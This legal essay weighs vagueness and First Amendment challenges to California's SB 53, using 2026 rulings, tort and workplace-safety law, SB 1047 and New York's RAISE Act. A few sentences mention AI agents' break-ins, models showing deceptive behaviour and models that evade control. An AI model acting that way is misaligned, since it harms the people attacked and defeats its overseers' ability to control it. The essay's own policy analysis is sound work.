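Product safety law works partly because products fail often enough to leave a record. A company that has sold a million heaters can count complaints, examine burned parts, and compare its heater with others. An AI developer has no such record of catastrophes, and nobody can work out from the two break-ins by OpenAI's agents how often such a break-in would cause a billion dollars in damage.

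Regulators of lead and benzene also knew something about how exposure led to harm. Doctors could measure lead in the blood and knew that clear symptoms of poisoning appeared at 80 to 100 micrograms per 100 grams. One study of benzene had found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers over 25 years, or roughly one extra death per 86 workers. A capability evaluation score is a little like a measured dose, but nobody knows how it relates to deaths. A model that does twice as well on a test of laboratory skills may be twice as dangerous, or no more dangerous if attackers cannot obtain the materials.

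All three federal laws also had a specialist agency to administer them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually has to rely on voluntary standards written mostly by industry, and it generally needs a hearing before it can order a recall (Congressional Research Service, 2018). But it can tell companies how it interprets the law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* has sections on what counts as a defect, when to report an unreasonable risk, and what knowledge the commission will attribute to a company. California has no agency responsible for giving companies this kind of guidance on catastrophic AI risk.

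The commission's safety standards also help companies. If a product violates one of them, the company must report it whether or not anybody thinks the risk is unreasonable, so the broad wording only has to cover dangers that the specific rules miss. SB 53 relies much more on its definition of catastrophic risk, because California has no list of tests that a model must pass.

Still, these regimes did without several things that critics of SB 53 might demand. The EPA regulated lead without a past disaster of the kind it feared and without isolating the harm caused by cars. Stevens did not require an exact probability or scientific certainty, although OSHA lost because it had not shown that the risk was significant. Companies have had to report unreasonable product risks for decades without a numerical definition of "unreasonable." A lack of precise measurements is therefore a weak reason to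 strike down SB 53, and a better one is that the law has no official who can turn imperfect measurements into guidance.

SB 53's incident reports could eventually supply some of the missing record, but product safety law requires more reporting. A manufacturer may have to report a heater that smoulders without hurting anyone, because the duty to report depends on the risk. Under SB 53, developers can leave most near misses unreported, including break-ins like the one at the Australian Medicare site, so the state will learn little from these incidents about how often to expect a serious attack.

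## Court rulings of 2026 on vague technology laws

In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked parts of a state law on children's privacy. The law restricted conduct that was "materially detrimental" to a child, and the judges found that companies could not tell what that meant. The ruling is a much closer precedent for a challenge to SB 53 than many of the others a developer could cite, which are decades old and concern wages, sugar or loitering.

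### "Materially detrimental" to a child

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The act covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. It lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. A federal trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked the whole act in 2023. The Ninth Circuit upheld only part of her order in 2024 and sent the case back, and she blocked the whole act again.

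On the second appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a three-judge panel lifted most of the new order but kept five provisions blocked as too vague, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026). Four of the provisions limit what businesses may do with children's personal information. One prohibits any use that a business "knows, or has reason to know," is materially detrimental to a child's physical health, mental health, or well-being. The other three restrict profiling children, collecting data that a service does not need, and reusing data for a new purpose. Each of these three has an exception for a business that can show a compelling reason why the practice is in children's best interests.

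The fifth provision concerns dark patterns, which are interface designs that undermine users' ability to choose. Among other things, it prohibits a business from using them to lead a child into any action that the business has reason to know is materially detrimental to that child.

California argued that the plain meaning of "materially detrimental" was meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state, or to the child's general health and happiness. Its examples were using a child's data to connect the child with a sexual abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. Smith called these examples extreme and thought the act gave no guidance on the harder cases of lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The makers of a game might know that its notifications keep some teenagers awake an extra half hour, but they could not tell from the act whether that was materially detrimental.

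The act also referred to harm to "a child," in the singular. A company with millions of young users could therefore face liability whenever one of them suffered harm that a regulator considered material. Children differ in what upsets them, so a company could not rely on how most of them would react. The judges agreed with NetChoice that this made subjective enforcement especially likely.

The state defended the phrase "best interests" by pointing to family law, where California courts have used it for years to decide custody. Smith accepted that it was clear enough in that setting. But a family court judge decides one child's case after hearing evidence about that child, and the California Supreme Court has said that bright-line rules are inappropriate for such decisions. The design code required a company to decide in advance, without such evidence, what was best for every child who might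 use its service.

California's last argument was that the words "reason to know" protected companies that were unaware of any harm. Smith acknowledged that a scienter requirement of this kind can make up for some vagueness, but he contrasted the design code with a federal drug law from an earlier Ninth Circuit case. That law punishes people who possess pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. People can judge from the facts they know whether someone is likely to make drugs with it, but a company could know exactly how its app affected a child's sleep and still not know whether the effect counted as a material detriment under the code.

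The ruling is preliminary. It means that NetChoice will probably win on these provisions, not that it has won.

### A facial challenge that succeeded despite some clear cases

Smith's opinion weakens one of California's better defences of SB 53. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a business that challenges a law on its face must usually show that the law is vague in every application. California had named some uses of children's data that almost anyone would call harmful, and Smith did not deny that the design code covered them, but he still upheld a facial block. He cited a plurality opinion in *Morales*, which said people can challenge a law on its face when vagueness "permeates" its text.

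The Ninth Circuit blocked the five provisions for vagueness alone, after Judge Freeman had found that NetChoice was unlikely to succeed in a First Amendment challenge to them. Smith said that courts must apply the vagueness doctrine rigorously when speech is involved, but he did not decide whether these provisions restricted speech.

The free speech arguments also required much more evidence than the vagueness argument. NetChoice challenged the whole act by attacking its definition of the businesses it covered. The judges rejected that challenge because NetChoice had not catalogued the kinds of companies and activities the act regulated, a task they admitted might be unrealistic. They did not require such a catalogue before ruling that "materially detrimental" was too vague. A developer planning an early challenge to SB 53 may therefore need less evidence for a vagueness claim than for a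 free speech claim.

Judge Freeman did, however, find that NetChoice was unlikely to show that one flexible standard in the design code was vague. The act requires businesses to estimate the age of their young users with a "reasonable level of certainty" that suits the risks of how they manage data, but it gives no percentage for either the certainty or the risk. A business could avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. The Ninth Circuit sent the provision back to her over free speech questions.

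SB 53 offers a similar way out for incident reports, which a developer in doubt can file anyway.

### The same objections applied to SB 53

SB 53 is much clearer than the design code about which harms count. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets numerical thresholds for casualties and damage and lists the kinds of model behaviour it covers, so developers don't have to wonder whether emotional harm is included.

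SB 53 also mostly avoids the problem of the single sensitive child, because one person's unusual reaction to a chatbot cannot amount to a catastrophe under the law, however badly it ends. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million. Under the design code, a negligent practice could cost a company that much if it affected 400 children, and up to $2.5 billion if it affected a million.

But the numerical thresholds in SB 53 set only how severe a harm must be. "Material" described severity in the design code, but in SB 53 it seems to describe how likely the harm must be, which the thresholds do not settle. Smith faulted the design code for giving no guidance on what "material" meant, and SB 53 gives no guidance on what makes a risk material.

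California could find some help in the definition of "reason to know" that it gave the court. Under that definition, taken from a law dictionary, a person can have reason to know a fact if there is a "substantial enough chance" that it exists. Smith did not object to this unquantified probability, but to the fact that a company could not tell which harms it was supposed to know about. The state could therefore argue that a law may leave a probability unquantified if it describes the event clearly, as SB 53 does.

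That is probably the state's best reading of the case, but a developer would have two replies. First, Smith did not need to decide whether "substantial enough" was clear, so his silence proves little. Second, SB 53 requires the developer to judge whether a risk is material. Even if it knew the exact probability, it would not know whether the risk was material, much like the company that knows all about a child's lost sleep. Like "reason to know" in the design code, "foreseeable" would not help, because it covers which facts the developer should have known, not how much risk is too much.

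The part of the opinion on "best interests" is also a warning to California. The state would defend SB 53 by pointing out that "material" and "foreseeable" are old legal words, but Smith did not accept an old legal phrase without an explanation of how it applied in a new setting. In securities cases, judges decide what is material from the records of a particular merger, usually after it has happened. A developer has to decide before any attack, and for users it has never met. It can at least examine one particular model, with test results and known safeguards. The design code gave companies less to go on when they had to work out what was best for all children.

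On balance, SB 53 is in a stronger position than the design code. A court would have to extend Smith's reasoning from unclear harms to an unclear probability, and courts have long accepted many laws that refer to a risk without quantifying it. But the state can no longer assume that a few obvious cases, such as a model that guides beginners through making nerve gas, would defeat a facial challenge.

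### Risk instead of actual harm

In January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii ruled in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a case brought by a satirical website. The judge faulted the state's law on deceptive election media for using a test based on the risk of harm instead of actual harm. Under such a test, a satirist has to guess before publishing whether a fake video might damage a candidate.

SB 53's definition is also about risk, so a developer could cite the case, but the comparison is fairly weak. Satire about politicians has some of the strongest protection in American law, and a writer cannot test how a joke will affect an election, while a developer can at least run its model against a practice network. A test based on actual harm would also defeat much of SB 53's purpose, because nobody would have to assess or disclose a danger until more than 50 people had been killed or seriously hurt. Judge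 Wright made a similar point in *Ethyl*.

The ruling matters more if a court decides that SB 53 mainly regulates speech.

### Making companies give opinions about risk

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court reviews a law that compels speech depends on the kind of speech. If a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, courts are lenient. For other commercial speech, they use intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. For most other speech, they use strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the state usually loses.

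In the first appeal over the design code, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) applied strict scrutiny to a duty to write risk reports. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether the service could harm them, including by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content." It then had to record any risk of "material detriment" and make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate it. The Attorney General could demand a copy of the report, but it stayed confidential.

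California said that a company could assess this risk without giving an opinion about what was harmful. Smith disagreed, using the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material about them. Smith reasoned that a company would have to decide which material on eating disorders was harmful to children before it could say whether this was a risk. The company would then have to block that material, so the state was using private companies as censors.

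Two parts of this reasoning would hurt SB 53. Smith held that the First Amendment applies even when a company must give its opinion only to the government, so California could not defend the quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services by saying the public does not see them. He also contrasted the design code's "vague and onerous" duty with a privacy regulation that makes large data companies report how many people have asked them to delete or correct their information. Unlike those counts, a summary of catastrophic risk may contain a good deal of judgment.

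But California would certainly quote another passage of the opinion, in which Smith wrote that a duty to measure some kinds of risk from a company's services, and to report them to the government, "might not create a problem." The problem with the design code was that it singled out the risk that children would see speech the state disliked. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. A developer might answer that instructions for making a pathogen are also content, but the act does not require the developer to block them. The developer has to say how it manages the danger, and has a lot of freedom to choose the method.

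### Climate reports and forecasts

The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* made California's position harder. The case concerned two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports every two years on their climate-related financial risks. SB 53 uses the same $500 million threshold for large developers.

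According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished between facts about a company's own operations and everything else. It applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions from a company's own facilities and the energy it buys, and let California enforce it. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because those reports concern others' conduct, and found that this requirement probably failed. It found that the requirement to report climate risks probably failed too. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change, a politically contested subject, should affect their strategy.

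Under this distinction, much of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose is factual. A model's release date, the tests its developer ran and the model's scores are facts about the developer's own product. The act also requires summaries of assessments the developer has already carried out, so the state is not making the developer invent a forecast.

Other parts are closer to the climate-risk reports. A developer that decides whether a model's deceptive behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is predicting an uncertain future. The prediction often depends on what third parties such as terrorists or hackers will do, and the court treated reports about third parties' emissions as noncommercial speech. Experts and politicians also disagree about how serious these dangers are. California would answer that the danger comes from the developer's own model, whereas a supplier's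 emissions come from the supplier's factory. That distinction is reasonable for a model that acts without human guidance, but less so for one that helps a person who already intends to attack.

The developer would benefit if a court treated these duties as noncommercial speech, because the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny and the court would probably also apply a stricter vagueness test to the words "material risk."

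The court said that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly, which would burden speech less than making companies write about them. By the same logic, a law that restricted dangerous models might be safer from a First Amendment challenge than SB 53, which its drafters presented as a transparency measure. But a company would probably face harsher consequences for releasing a model in breach of such a law than for a missing report, and a court might then demand a clearer definition of the risk.

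The decision could still change. Judge Mark Bennett, who also sat on both NetChoice panels, would have blocked all of the emissions law as well. According to the National Law Review, he argued that facts about a company's emissions do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court adopted that view, even SB 53's plainest factual disclosures would be open to legal challenge.

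*Sanchez* also shows how quickly business groups can get a disclosure requirement suspended. The Ninth Circuit suspended the climate-risk reporting requirement on November 18, 2025, while it considered the appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. The first reports were due six weeks later, on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect.

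### "High-level summary," with a list attached

A California law on AI training data has done better against a vagueness challenge. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law did not make clear which systems and datasets it covered or how much detail it required, and that developers would disclose too much as a precaution. That argument could also apply to SB 53. Disclosing too much does a company little harm in a confidential incident report, but more in a document it has to publish, which competitors can read.

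Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone." But the statute lists 12 topics that the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information. The summary must also give the number of data points, but developers can use general ranges.

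The list is not complete, and xAI said it could not know what else to include. Judge Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit has found laws clear enough even when they listed no factors, so an incomplete list was probably sufficient. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset," but Bernal pointed out that the company had used the word throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty. He left open whether the law distinguishes data used in "training" from data used in "development," because he needed more evidence about how the industry uses those words.

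Other companies' compliance also made the law look workable. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing. The article made this point about xAI's claim that its datasets were trade secrets, but the point also applies to vagueness, because a company has trouble arguing that nobody can understand a law its competitors are following.

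Bernal's reasoning would help California defend SB 53's requirements for frontier AI frameworks, because the act lists ten topics that each framework must cover, much as the training data law lists 12. His remark about "dataset" could also make it harder for developers to challenge the act. A company that uses the term "catastrophic risk" throughout its own framework, and sets thresholds for it, would struggle to argue in court that the term is meaningless.

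The argument is weaker for "material risk." Engineers can usually agree on whether they have a dataset, but people who use the word "risk" every day may still disagree about how much risk is material. Bernal's ruling supports a vague phrase when the list after it clarifies what the phrase leaves open. SB 53's lists describe harms and kinds of behaviour, but nothing in the law specifies how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as material.

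Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to the free speech claim. He reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they give people information they can use to choose between AI models. He was tempted to use the more lenient test for factual disclosures, but thought the Supreme Court had mostly confined it to misleading advertising. He also said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

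### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

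Supporters of AI regulation are more worried about the free speech argument than about vagueness. In July 2026, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts were concerned a broad First Amendment ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could extend to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling that "high-level summary" was too vague would probably do less damage to other laws, because they use different words.

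California could win the appeal and still leave SB 53 open to challenge. If the court upholds the law under intermediate scrutiny, as Bernal did, developers will still have a reasonable basis for suing over other disclosure duties, and a state would have to justify each one with evidence. California has therefore asked for the more lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, asked for the same test in a brief it filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compares the training data summaries to ingredient labels and nutrition facts, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

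The comparison to ingredient labels suits training data quite well, since a dataset is roughly an ingredient, but it suits SB 53 less well. A food company can measure the salt in its product, while a developer reporting on catastrophic risk is often estimating the chance of something that has never happened. A victory based on this comparison might protect the list of tests in a transparency report but leave the developer's conclusions about risk open to a later challenge.

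### Colorado's "reasonable care" law

xAI also sued over a Colorado law that relied on a much older legal standard. Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination." It covered important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The penalty was up to $20,000 per violation, and only the state's Attorney General could enforce it.

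xAI filed *X.AI v. Weiser* on April 9, 2026, less than three months before Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI argued that the law was vague because it did not define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination," and relied on the Attorney General to clarify them by rulemaking. The company also claimed that the law violated the First Amendment, interfered with interstate commerce and denied equal protection.

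xAI focused its vagueness claim on newer terms, which determined what a company had to take care about. Baker Botts's list of the challenged terms does not include "reasonable care," which judges have long applied to accidents. A developer challenging SB 53 might similarly attack "material risk" and leave "foreseeable" alone.

Two of xAI's claims are in some tension. The company argued that "algorithmic discrimination" was undefined, but it also attacked the statute's definition of the term because it exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. A court could have answered that the law did define the term and that xAI disliked the definition.

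Regulations can cure some of the vagueness in a broad standard, as *Hoffman Estates* recognised, but the complaint about rulemaking shows that until an agency writes them, a company can argue that the legislature has left it to guess what the law requires. Colorado had planned such rules and was sued before its law took effect. SB 53 does not provide for rules on catastrophic risk, so California cannot tell a court that future rules will clarify the standard.

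KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reported that xAI's complaint approvingly quoted Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the bill with reservations. The complaint also cited similar concerns from Attorney General Phil Weiser, whom xAI was suing as the law's enforcer. Weiser was among the Democrats who had successfully pressed the legislature to delay the law. xAI also objected that the law contained no statement of purpose and no findings about the discrimination it prohibited. Judges can use such statements to interpret unclear words, and SB 53 does include legislative findings.

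The U.S. Justice Department intervened in the case, but no judge ruled on the vagueness claim because the case was still stayed when Colorado replaced the law. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a duty of reasonable care is clear enough for AI developers, but it shows that a lawsuit and political pressure can help change a law before a court interprets it.

### Whether anyone has challenged SB 53

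News outlets do not appear to have reported any constitutional challenge to SB 53. xAI, the developer that has been most willing to sue, seems to have chosen to comply with it. xAI's motion against the training data law cites the company's own *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated December 30, 2025. That was the day after xAI sued over the training data law and two days before SB 53 took effect.

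Developers have practical reasons to wait before suing over SB 53. The law lets a large developer write a framework in its own terms and choose its own thresholds, whereas xAI said that the training data law would make it reveal trade secrets. A developer that sued would also have to say publicly in court that it could not tell whether its models posed a catastrophic risk. If it waited and the state later sought a penalty, it could still raise vagueness as a defence, and would then have an actual dispute to cite.

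Whether the *NetChoice* ruling is binding would depend on where such a case was heard. Federal trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit. If the Attorney General sued in state court, the judge could adopt Smith's reasoning or reject it, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings on the federal Constitution do not bind California's state courts. New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, so judges there could also reach a different conclusion about similar wording.

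## Reasonable care and liability for harm

xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law apparently left "reasonable care" alone, and American courts hardly ever find that standard too unclear to apply. Yet it is at least as open-ended as "material risk." It comes with no probability, no list of harms and no list of forbidden acts. California could fairly ask why an AI developer needs more notice than a driver or a surgeon gets.

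### How negligence works without a list of forbidden acts

A person is negligent if they injure someone by failing to take reasonable care. People owe this duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and it already applies to AI developers, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The duty can cover a particular mistake even if no legislature foresaw it.

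The best-known account of what the duty requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the loss if it did, and the burden of taking precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden is less than the probability multiplied by the loss. Hand thought it fair to expect someone on board during working hours because the harbour was so busy.

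Consider again the company whose model has an untested ability to break into networks. Suppose its experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and they expect a certain safeguard to halve that chance. The safeguard would then reduce expected harm by between $50,000 and $5 million a year. Whichever expert is right, the company should adopt it if it costs $20,000 a year and need not if it costs $20 million. The disagreement matters only if the safeguard costs between $50,000 and $5 million a year. At $1 million, the company has a duty to adopt it if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 500.

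Negligence has an advantage over SB 53's definition because its formula needs no fixed probability. The cost of the precaution serves as the cut-off, and many decisions are the same across a wide range of estimates. SB 53's definition gives a developer nothing to compare a risk with when deciding whether it is "material".

The arithmetic is only a rough guide. Judges seldom give juries the formula and usually ask them only what a reasonably careful person would have done. Two years later, Hand conceded that the cost of care was the only one of his three quantities anyone could ever measure, and often not even that. If the worst plausible attack would cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the $20 million safeguard becomes required at any probability above 1 in 2,500, and nobody can say with much confidence which loss to use.

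Misuse by third parties adds legal uncertainty to the numerical uncertainty. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a developer that releases a model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it, and someone then uses it to write a destructive computer worm. Courts today tend to excuse a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Public warnings from AI companies make that defense harder to use, but foreseeability is a flexible concept, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse they could foresee. A developer could therefore be liable in some states but not others for releasing the same model.

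### Why courts accept such an open standard

Part of the explanation is that "reasonable care" is among the most settled common-law terms, and under *Connally* a settled meaning weighs heavily against a finding of vagueness. People also learn from practice what care is reasonable. A trucking company deciding how often to check its brakes can look at the manufacturer's manual, other trucking companies' practices and a long record of accidents.

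The remedy also matters, because an ordinary negligence case decides which of two parties should bear the loss from an injury that has already happened. It doesn't punish the defendant for disobeying an order. The jury considers one accident and one or two precautions that might have prevented it, so by the time of trial, "reasonable care" has usually narrowed to a specific question, such as whether the company should have run a two-week test.

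Much of this no longer applies if the state seeks a penalty before any harm, because there is no accident to focus on and an official chooses which of many possible precautions to complain about. Some vagueness is still tolerated in such cases. States punish reckless driving when nobody is hit, and the federal product safety law penalises companies that keep quiet about an unreasonable risk. But drivers know what a dangerous road looks like, so a more useful comparison for AI is a law that applies a broad safety duty to unusual workplaces and still tells employers what it requires.

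### "Recognized hazards" at work

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers dangers that no specific regulation addresses. It requires employers to keep their workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can cite and fine an employer even if no one has been injured.

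Employers get notice mainly from the word "recognized," which covers a hazard if the employer knew of it or if it was common knowledge in the industry. The D.C. Circuit adopted that reading in *National Realty* (1973), in an opinion by Judge Wright, who later wrote *Ethyl*. A construction foreman had died after riding on the running board of a front-end loader. Wright explained that an employer's ignorance is no excuse if safety experts familiar with the industry would know of the danger. But he set aside the penalty because the government had not specified what the company should have done to stop employees from riding on the equipment. Officials have to name feasible steps and show that those steps would have helped.

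The commission that reviews OSHA's citations reads the word "likely" in the clause to mean that an accident, if it happened, would probably kill or seriously injure someone. The government does not have to prove that the accident itself was probable, which is the hardest estimate to make. A court could not easily apply this reading to "material risk" in SB 53, because the statute already deals with severity through its casualty and damage thresholds.

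In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied the clause to a danger for which there was very little industry practice. A killer whale, Tilikum, had drowned a trainer in 2010, and OSHA cited the park for letting trainers work too close to the animals during shows. SeaWorld argued that it had no fair notice of what the clause required. The court upheld the citation by two votes to one. SeaWorld's own incident reports and training rules showed that it recognised the hazard, and it already kept trainers further away from Tilikum than from other whales, so it could have anticipated the kind of precaution OSHA wanted. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He objected that the government was regulating the ordinary risks of a spectacle, much as if it had banned tackling in football.

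Like SeaWorld, an AI developer may have few competitors. But it has its own test results, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the capabilities it considers dangerous. If the invented company's framework named autonomous hacking as a danger and the company had a standard test for it, a rule based on recognised hazards would give it good notice. Because the definition also covers hazards the industry recognises, the rule would apply even to a rival that had avoided learning about them.

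The comparison is weaker for the ability that nobody has tested. Everyone in the industry recognises that some model could attack a hospital, but the company does not know whether this model can, whereas SeaWorld knew that Tilikum had been involved in earlier deaths. OSHA must also identify a feasible precaution. California's Attorney General would not have to do so to win a case about an unreported risk, because SB 53 requires disclosure and leaves precautions mostly to the developer.

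### SB 1047's duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have put a broad safety duty directly on AI developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol with protections that satisfied a duty to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing such harm and take reasonable care over safeguards. A separate provision banned release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

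The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes by models. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, and it set no number for mass casualties. SB 53 is much clearer about the kinds of harm it covers.

Business groups had complained about unclear terms from the start, and the drafters accepted some of their points. An early version exempted a developer that could show its model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, allowing for a "reasonable margin for safety." The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) asked how close was too close and what margin was reasonable. It also objected that the developer had to decide this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's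 *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) repeats that complaint, calls the timing confusing, and proposes deleting the exemption. It also notes that the draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably required them only to try, and replaces the word with a plain prohibition.

In August, the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the change probably gave up some rigour for legal certainty, since "reasonable care" has centuries of precedent and "reasonable assurance" does not. Some opponents had criticized the old phrase as a demand to guarantee safety, though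 the bill said the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

The amendments did not satisfy the opponents. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked whether it could ever be reasonable for a developer to go ahead with a model without totally eliminating the possibility of misuse. Under ordinary negligence law, it can be. Car makers know that some buyers will drive drunk, but the law requires them to take sensible precautions, not to prevent all drunk driving. A letter published by Mozilla (2024) also listed a lack of clarity among the features of the bill that could hurt people who depend on open-source technology.

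The better objection came from House Science Committee Democrats, who wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were badly underdeveloped, and that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem. If so, developers could not learn what reasonable care meant by observing how others practiced it, as most people do. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered a similar complaint in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed to draft federal guidance and to commitments the largest developers had already made, and argued that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. Under the bill, developers were to consider industry best practice and guidance from standards bodies, so the bill's meaning could develop with the field.

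Other supporters said the duty was hardly new. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan told Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, that AI developers already have a duty of reasonable care, like everyone else, but that it cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's benefits.

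The bill clarified "reasonable care" a little by naming four considerations for judging it: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None was conclusive, but a company unsure whether its care was reasonable could at least read its competitors' published protocols.

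These considerations applied to "reasonable care," but the ban on release did not use that phrase and depended only on whether an unreasonable risk existed. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide, defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, a circular definition that gives no guidance. A developer could have tested its model diligently, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and still broken the law if a judge later disagreed. Courts might have read the two provisions together and excused a careful developer, but the text did not require them to.

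The penalties were also much heavier than under SB 53. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Since covered models had to cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum would usually have been at least $10 million.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had asked the drafters to focus the bill on companies that cause catastrophes instead of on enforcement before any harm occurred. The August amendments accordingly limited penalties for developers who breached the safety duties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings took this to mean that the Attorney General could not sue before that point, but the bill still allowed an injunction for any violation. This division is sensible if the concern is fair notice, because a company facing an injunction can argue about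 what reasonable care requires and get a judge's answer before it owes a fine.

The governor's veto message barely addresses whether the duty was too vague. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and lacked a basis in empirical analysis. He wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable," but did not criticise "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk." SB 53 nevertheless left out both the duty and the ban.

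### New York's change of wording

New York's legislature tried the same approach a year later, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill banned deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The ban, like California's, did not mention care, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses it under the heading "Strict Liability." That label goes a bit far, because a judge deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would probably consider what precautions were available.

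Critics thought the phrase was too vague. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), published shortly before the vote, warned that nobody agreed on what "unreasonable risk" required or who should decide. It described penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

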